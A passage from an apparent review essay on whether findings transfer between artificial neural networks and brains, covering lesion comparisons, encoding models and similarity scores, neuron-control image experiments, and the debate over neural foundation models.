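The counting and veto networks for exclusive-or work differently, but lesioning $h_2$ makes both fail on the same input, so a shared symptom is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Fridriksson and colleagues give a real example. Patients who don't respond to a picture are often engaged with the task but can't retrieve the word or its sounds, whereas a heavily damaged model may fail to respond because its next-token probabilities have collapsed altogether.

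A mismatch can be more informative, as with the missing errors of sound, where the difference in symptoms led to a plausible difference in mechanism. But mismatches can have other causes. The patients in the stroke study had had a long time to adapt to the damage, while most of the lesioned models had none. Random noise in a weight matrix also differs from the death of a patch of tissue. The retraining in *Bridging Brains and Models* suggests a fairer comparison, in which researchers would lesion a model, let it relearn with the damaged parts frozen, and then compare its errors with those of patients.

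Matching a lesioned model to a patient would be more convincing if it led to a prediction that could fail. Researchers could choose a lesion because its picture-naming errors match a particular patient's, then check whether the lesioned model also reproduces that patient's sentence-completion errors more often than models with other, equally severe lesions do. Fridriksson and colleagues gave their model both tests, so they already have most of the data needed for this.

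## Whether findings transfer between artificial networks and brains

Comparisons with patients rely on the errors a damaged system makes. Neuroscientists more often compare the internal activity of intact systems. They show a brain and an artificial network the same pictures or sentences and measure how well the activity in one predicts the activity in the other.

### Encoding models and similarity scores

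An *encoding model* is a fitted formula that turns a network's activations into predictions of brain activity. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey 1,000 photographs and records one neuron's firing rate for each. The experimenter then runs the same photographs through a network trained to recognise objects and saves the activations of one layer. If $x_i$ is the list of activations for photograph $i$ and $y_i$ is the neuron's firing rate, the fit chooses one weight per unit:

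$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot \beta)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the weights small, because a layer often has more units than there are photographs and the fit would otherwise memorise the data. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on photographs not used in the fit. For a whole brain area, researchers usually report the median over its neurons. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks this way.

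Other researchers train a network on the recordings themselves. The model in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) takes in the pixels of an image and gives one output for each recorded neuron in a monkey's primary visual cortex. The data came from anaesthetised macaques that saw 270 natural images, 20 times each. The repeats are necessary because a neuron's response to the same image varies. Averaging the responses removes some of this noise, and the remaining noise limits the score that even a perfect model could reach.

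A different kind of score compares two populations without fitting a weight for each unit. If two photographs produce similar activity in one system, they should also do so in the other. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, measures how far this holds:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert \, \lVert Y^T Y \rVert}$$

Each row of $X$ or $Y$ holds one system's responses to one photograph, with each unit's average response subtracted. The result is 1 if the two systems have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if their responses are unrelated.

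A network can score high on either measure without working as the brain does, as the exclusive-or networks show. Suppose a brain cell fires when exactly one of two lights is on. The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ from the counting network predicts the cell's firing perfectly, and so does $h_3 + h_4$ from the comparing network. Both networks score 1, although one counts the lights and the other compares them. The score shows only that each layer contains the necessary information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

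Recording more cells can help. If the brain worked by comparing and the experimenter also recorded its two comparing cells, CKA would be 1 for the comparing network and 0.04 for the counting network. But nobody would know in advance which cells to record.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Real networks score almost as evenly as these toy ones. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung compared image networks with very different designs to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Within each of three brain areas, the networks' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. The exception was the primary visual cortex, where networks built to copy its known properties did clearly better.

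The networks might be equally good models of the brain, or the scores might fail to distinguish them. Han, Poggio and Cheung investigated these possibilities with a test whose answer was known. They replaced the monkey's neurons with units from an artificial network and checked whether the standard scores could be used to identify that network's design among six candidates. The correct candidate had the same design but was usually trained from a different random start.

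For most layers, the encoding model gave the correct design the highest score, but for several layers in three of the networks it gave a wrong one the highest score. The most troubling mistake involved ResNet18, a feed-forward network, in which activity passes through the layers once. Some of its layers best matched CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which activity also loops back. Neuroscientists still debate whether vision depends on such loops, and Han, Poggio and Cheung cite an earlier study that argued for them partly because recurrent networks predicted brain activity better. Their result weakens that part of the argument, but not other evidence for recurrence.

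CKA always put the correct design first, but some wrong designs came close. To measure how clearly a score separates the right candidate from the rest, they used an *identifiability index*:

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{\text{correct score} - \text{mean wrong score}}{\text{correct score} + \text{mean wrong score}}$$

If the correct network scores 0.80 and the wrong ones average 0.70, the index is 0.10 / 1.50, or about 0.07. If the wrong ones average 0.40, the index rises to 0.33. An index above zero doesn't guarantee that the correct network scores highest, because the formula averages over the wrong candidates. Five wrong networks with scores of 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.65 also average 0.70, so the index is still about 0.07, but one of them outscores the correct network.

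The index was higher in deeper layers and also depended on the images. Photographs and realistic synthetic objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score had used for two early visual areas. The texture set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the others, which may partly explain the difference.

Neuroscientists usually care less about one exact design than about a broad principle, such as whether the brain does something like a transformer's attention step. Han, Poggio and Cheung therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact design. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. CKA showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups in 15 layers of the three target networks, and the encoding model showed none in 10.

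These tests were also easier than any with a real brain. The targets had no noise, the correct design was among the six candidates in the main test, and the experimenters sampled 3,000 units per layer. They roughly estimate that the coverage typical of monkey experiments would correspond to 1 to 200 units per layer. Using every unit in the layer made CKA considerably more reliable, so better recording technology should help.

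In perhaps the most awkward result, AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, predicted the monkey's neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet that had started from different random weights. The scores barely distinguished the monkey from a second AlexNet, which suggests that they had nearly reached their limit as a way of identifying a design. Further gains on the leaderboard would then be little help in working out which design the brain uses.

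### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model, which predicts neurons' responses from a network's units, can score well even if half of a layer's units respond to something that no neuron represents, because the fit gives those units weights near zero. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore ran the fit in the other direction and predicted the units of image networks from neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. These predictions were much less accurate than those from units to neurons. Comparisons between two monkeys did not show this imbalance.

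The reverse test can reveal a difference, as it does for the cell that fires for exactly one light. The counting network predicts the cell perfectly, but the cell can't predict $h_1$ at all, because the average of $h_1$ is 1 both when the cell is silent (from counts of 0 and 2) and when it fires.

Reverse prediction has its own weakness, because a network can score poorly when the experimenter has not recorded all the relevant cells. If the brain worked by comparing, and the experimenter recorded only the cell that adds up the two comparisons, that cell would predict $h_3$ with a correlation of just 0.58, even though $h_3$ belongs to the correct model. The comparison between monkeys is therefore essential, because their recordings are incomplete in similar ways. If two monkeys' recordings predict each other equally well in both directions, missing cells are a less likely explanation for the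 networks' poor result.

Language models and people can also differ in which sentences they represent as similar. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" describe the same event, while "The cat chased the dog" reverses it. *Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements of sentence similarity with the similarity of four models' activations. People's judgements depended on who did what to whom, while the models' activations, taken as a whole, followed grammatical form. Some attention heads did carry the roles reliably, so the information was present but had much less influence on the overall pattern. A similarity score for an entire layer would mostly reflect what the layer represents most strongly, the same bias that Lampinen and colleagues found with their easy and hard features.

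Networks and brains can also differ in how their activity develops over time. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined a large network trained to predict the responses of the mouse visual system. The analysis arranged stimuli by the activity they produced and neurons by the stimuli they responded to, and followed both over time. The network predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well but processed the stimuli differently from the mouse, making it only a "partial digital twin".

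### Grid cells that depend on the modeller

Some arguments about brains rely on features that artificial networks develop without anyone building them in. Neurons called *grid cells*, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal crosses any of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. Several groups trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units with similar lattices. This suggested that a system develops grid cells simply by learning to track its position.

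In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the explanation by training many such networks with different designs and settings. Learning to track position was not enough to produce lattices. The lattices depended on the modeller's particular choices, especially how the training target represented position, and other reasonable choices gave networks that did the task without grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that such results may come from implementation details that modellers adjusted after the fact, rather than from any basic truth about the task or the brain.

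If a feature appears under only a few of the settings that solve a task, the task alone doesn't explain it, and the modeller has to justify the settings from biology. Grid cells could still be useful for navigation, and the networks' lattices could still be real. The place-cell-like tuning in Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the same question. It appeared without anyone aiming for it, but we would still need to know how many other models that predict line breaks have it. The similar curves in openly available models help because they show that the feature survives changes in design.

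### Images designed to control neurons

Experimenters can also use an encoding model to design stimuli. With the network standing in for the brain, they use feature visualisation to make an image that should strongly excite one neuron, and then show the image to the animal.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images to control the activity of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. According to *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), they used an encoding model based on AlexNet for two tests. The images had to drive a chosen neuron harder than hundreds of natural images did in the first test, and excite one neuron strongly while keeping its recorded neighbours quiet in the second. The designed images outperformed the natural ones in both tests.

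Controlling a neuron's firing is harder to achieve by luck than a high correlation. If a model had only learned which natural images go with which responses, there would be no reason to expect it to be right about an image unlike any of them. One limit, according to the same summary, is that the experiments did not examine what the monkeys saw. Control shows that the model can predict what excites the neuron, but the change in firing might have little effect on the rest of the brain.

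Later work used control to compare models. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that hundreds of networks now predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. They compared a ResNet-50 network that had ordinary training with a robust version, trained to resist tiny image changes meant to fool a network. At many recording sites in the face-selective areas of two macaques, the two versions predicted responses to new natural images almost equally well.

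The experimenters then selected the five most reliable sites in each animal. Starting from ten photographs, each model produced series of 11 images intended to raise or lower a site's response in steps. The monkey saw these images the next day. The table shows the average correlation between intended and recorded responses.

| | Robust version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
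| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The images also suggested that the robust version worked mostly by altering the contours of whole faces, while the ordinary one relied more on local texture such as hair and fur. Five sites per animal is a small sample, and the result may not hold for noisier neurons because only the most reliable sites were chosen, but the gap was large in both monkeys.

The same group extended the method to leading models in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). Each sweep targeted 11 firing rates, some far beyond a neuron's usual range. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity differed in how well they could control it. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, argues that control over a neuron's full range is an essential test for any model called a "digital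 twin", because a nearly perfect prediction score can rest on accidental correlations in natural images.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) also found that models which failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency detail that had little effect on the neurons to the images. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work. Their explanation is that prediction and control test different things about the fitted weights.

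A case with two image features shows how. Let $a$ be a coarse feature that varies a good deal among natural images, with a standard deviation of 10, and $b$ an unrelated fine feature with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The neuron responds only to $a$, but the fit gets the weight on $b$ wrong:

$$\text{neuron: } a \qquad\qquad \text{fitted model: } a + 3b$$

The mistake has little effect on predictions for natural images. The term $3b$ typically contributes 0.3 to a prediction that varies by about 10, so the prediction's correlation with the neuron's response is above 0.999. But the most efficient way to raise the prediction is to change $a$ and $b$ in proportion to their weights, which means changing $b$ three times as much as $a$. Raising $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 3 raises the prediction by 1 + 9 = 10, but raises the neuron's response by only 1.

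The new image is also outside the natural range, because a change of 3 in $b$ is 30 times its usual variation. If a better model designs an image by raising $a$ by 10 and leaving $b$ unchanged, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 10. The faulty model can therefore make correct predictions about another model's images even though its own images fail.

The same thing happens inside artificial networks, where Grant and colleagues showed that steering can push activations into states that no input produces. In both cases the natural data barely constrain some directions, and an optimiser moves far along them.

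The theory makes the control results somewhat harder to interpret. The error in the example is in the fitted weights, not in the network's features. According to Wang, Prince and colleagues, the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons determine which weights are most likely to be wrong. A network that represents images much as the brain does could therefore still fail at control because the experimenter had too little data to fit the weights properly. A fairer way to rank the networks would be to repeat the fit with more images and check whether the gap between them shrinks.

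### Stimuli on which models disagree

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia, argues for designing stimuli to distinguish between candidate models. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a recent review he co-wrote, he gives the example of handwritten digits. People and all the models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which model is most like a person. The experimenter instead searches for an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then asks people what they see. Kriegeskorte calls such images *controversial stimuli*.

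Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte ran such an experiment in 2020. Some of their networks learned only to map an image to a label. Others also learned what images with each label look like, so they could in effect measure how well a 3 or a 7 would account for the image. A model of the second type best predicted people's judgements of controversial digits. No model fully explained those judgements, and tests on ordinary digits would have concealed this failure.

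Prince and colleagues applied the same idea to neurons. They made images that one version of ResNet-50 predicted would excite a recording site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust version's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

This is the most efficient kind of experiment for choosing between two accounts, much like adding 1 to $h_2$ to separate the counting network from the veto network. But it needs good candidates to start with, because it only identifies the least wrong of the models tested, and a later model may do better. It also requires an image on which the models differ. The counting and comparing networks give the same output for every possible input, so an experimenter could only tell them apart by studying their internal workings.

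### Physical differences and the conclusions they block

Brains and artificial networks differ in so many ways that a list of differences proves little by itself. A difference matters only if it affects the particular conclusion being drawn.

| Difference | Conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|
| **Plasticity.** A brain changes with use and after damage. A trained network's weights stay fixed. | The immediate effect of a lesion in a network predicts a patient's lasting deficit. |
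| **Noise.** A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. A unit's normally doesn't. | A code that depends on small, exact differences in activation would also work in a brain. |
| **Cell types.** Neurons differ in shape, chemistry and timing, and most either excite or inhibit their targets. A unit can do both. | One unit corresponds to one neuron. |
| **Feedback.** Brain areas send signals back to the areas that supply them. Many image networks run in one direction only. | The order of layers in the network is the order of processing in the brain. |
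| **Development.** Genes, growth and experience shape a brain. Training starts from random weights and reduces a loss. | A feature arises in the brain for the same reason as in the network. |
| **Body.** A brain acts through muscles and senses. Most networks have neither. | The nervous system must compute everything that the network has to compute. |

The finches that permanently lost the area Nif illustrate the first row, since some of their songs were badly degraded at first but normal again by the second day. Letting a lesioned network relearn would narrow that gap, but the difference in cell types is harder to overcome. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises the diversity of brain cells. Drugs and genetic tools act on particular types, and one of the songbird experiments silenced many of the inhibitory cells in a region. Such silencing has no natural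 counterpart in an artificial network with interchangeable units, unless the modeller builds in a distinction between types.

The rows on feedback and the body draw on *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill. Most inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station for vision, do not come from the eye, and many come back from the visual cortex, although textbooks often describe vision as a flow from the eye through the relay station to the cortex. Brunton and Tuthill also describe a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Its body and the swirling water produce the movement without brain activity, so a network trained to reproduce that swimming might compute something that a live fish does not need to compute.

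None of these differences rules out all comparison. A network can show that a task is possible with certain information even though biological neurons are noisy, and its lack of a body matters less for modelling the first moments of recognising a photograph than for walking. Brunton and Tuthill themselves argue that brains are modular and that studying their parts in isolation is valuable. For instance, all visual signals for forming images leave the eye through one type of cell, so a modeller can treat the retina as a unit with a well-defined output.

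### The debate over foundation models of the brain

Several well-funded teams now train large networks on brain recordings and expect them to keep improving with more data, as language models did. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those that released or began building such *foundation models* in 2026. The article covers an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in which Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

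Part of the case for these models is practical. Meta (2026) describes its model TRIBE v2 as a digital twin that predicts the human brain's response to almost any sight or sound, so that researchers can test theories without human subjects. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that, for people who weren't in its training data, TRIBE v2 predicts the group's average response better than most of those people's own scans do. The model also reproduced, at least roughly, the results of classic brain-imaging experiments that locate areas for faces, places and written words. If a model can predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet, researchers could use it to choose which ones are worth the cost of scanning.

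*Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, another essay in The Transmitter, calls for neuroscientists to pool recordings from around the world and build the computing resources for large models. The "bitter lesson" is a saying in AI that general methods with more data and computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. If the brain has no simple description, simple models of it would be wrong. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credits advances in AI with helping to give neuroscience better atlases, tools and models than it had a decade ago.

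The opposing case is that such models may not explain the brain. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, compares them with Newton's laws, which its author used to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms and legs. A model with a huge number of parameters may never yield anything so compact. Researchers could end up with a model that is more convenient to study than the brain but no better understood, which extends Lillicrap and Kording's worry about artificial networks to networks that stand in for brains.

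Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) raise a sharper objection in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm network received signals from the fly's senses, and a second artificial network learned, by trial and reward, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking can't be evidence that the worm's wiring is right for walking. The second network presumably supplied what the wiring lacked, much as Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings gave the right answers for language models with random weights.

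The sphinx is a warning about models that imitate behaviour through a trained intermediate component, and not every foundation model works this way. But an encoding model also has a fitted component between the network and the neurons, and the experimenter needs to know how much of the model's success is due to that component. A good control would repeat the whole procedure with a network that should fail, such as one with random weights or the wrong animal's wiring. *Breaking the jar* goes further, arguing that foundation models of animals' brains and behaviour must carefully account for each animal's body to give any insight into biology.

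The two sides are closer than the question suggests. A model of the visual cortex that passes a control test with new images can be trusted to some extent for experiments, even if no one can explain how it works. It becomes an explanation only after someone has found how it produces its predictions and checked that account in an animal. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, also in The Transmitter, Mariya Toneva describes work of this kind. Language models trained only on text can predict how the auditory cortex responds to speech, which is odd because they have never received sound. To find out what this resemblance depended on, Toneva's group developed a technique for locating and disturbing representations inside the language model.

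### Methods, hypotheses and mechanisms

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from treating the transfer of methods and the transfer of findings as the same thing. A method can work in both brains and artificial networks even if none of its findings carry over. Feature accentuation, the technique behind the image sweeps, began as a way to explain what units in image networks respond to, and Prince and colleagues turned it into an experiment on living neurons. Functional localisers were developed for brain imaging and later applied to language models, with good results for language and poor ones for reasoning about beliefs. A method's assumptions must hold in the new system, but researchers can check this without deciding whether the two systems work alike.

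Hypotheses transfer easily from artificial networks to brains because they can be proposed before there is evidence for them. The network that plays Space Invaders suggested an explanation of the Sprague effect in cats, and the line-break circuit suggests one way a brain could measure its distance from a wall, but neither is yet evidence about animals. The difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 has more support because it led to a prediction that was tested. If neurons in the face areas respond more to the contours of whole faces than to patches of hair and fur, the robust version's images should control them better, and they did. This result supports a claim about what the neurons respond to, but it doesn't show how the brain computes that response.

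A mechanism carries over only if corresponding parts do corresponding things, and no comparison described here shows this for a complete mechanism. Han, Poggio and Cheung regard a good prediction score as a first step, after which researchers must check the anatomy separately. A model that needs connections the brain doesn't have is wrong about the mechanism, however well it predicts. In the simulated zebrafish, for example, a model that predicted almost perfectly relied on connections that the fish lacked.

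Fruit flies are probably the best animals for attempting the full test. Biologists have almost complete wiring diagrams of the fly's brain and nerve cord, tools for silencing particular types of cell, and simulations of its body. The strengths of many connections and the link between nerves and muscles are still uncertain, so a modeller has to fit them, and the sphinx shows how much error fitting can hide. The modeller could fix all the fitted parts first, then silence one type of cell in the model and record the predicted change in gait before anyone silences the same cells in a walking fly.
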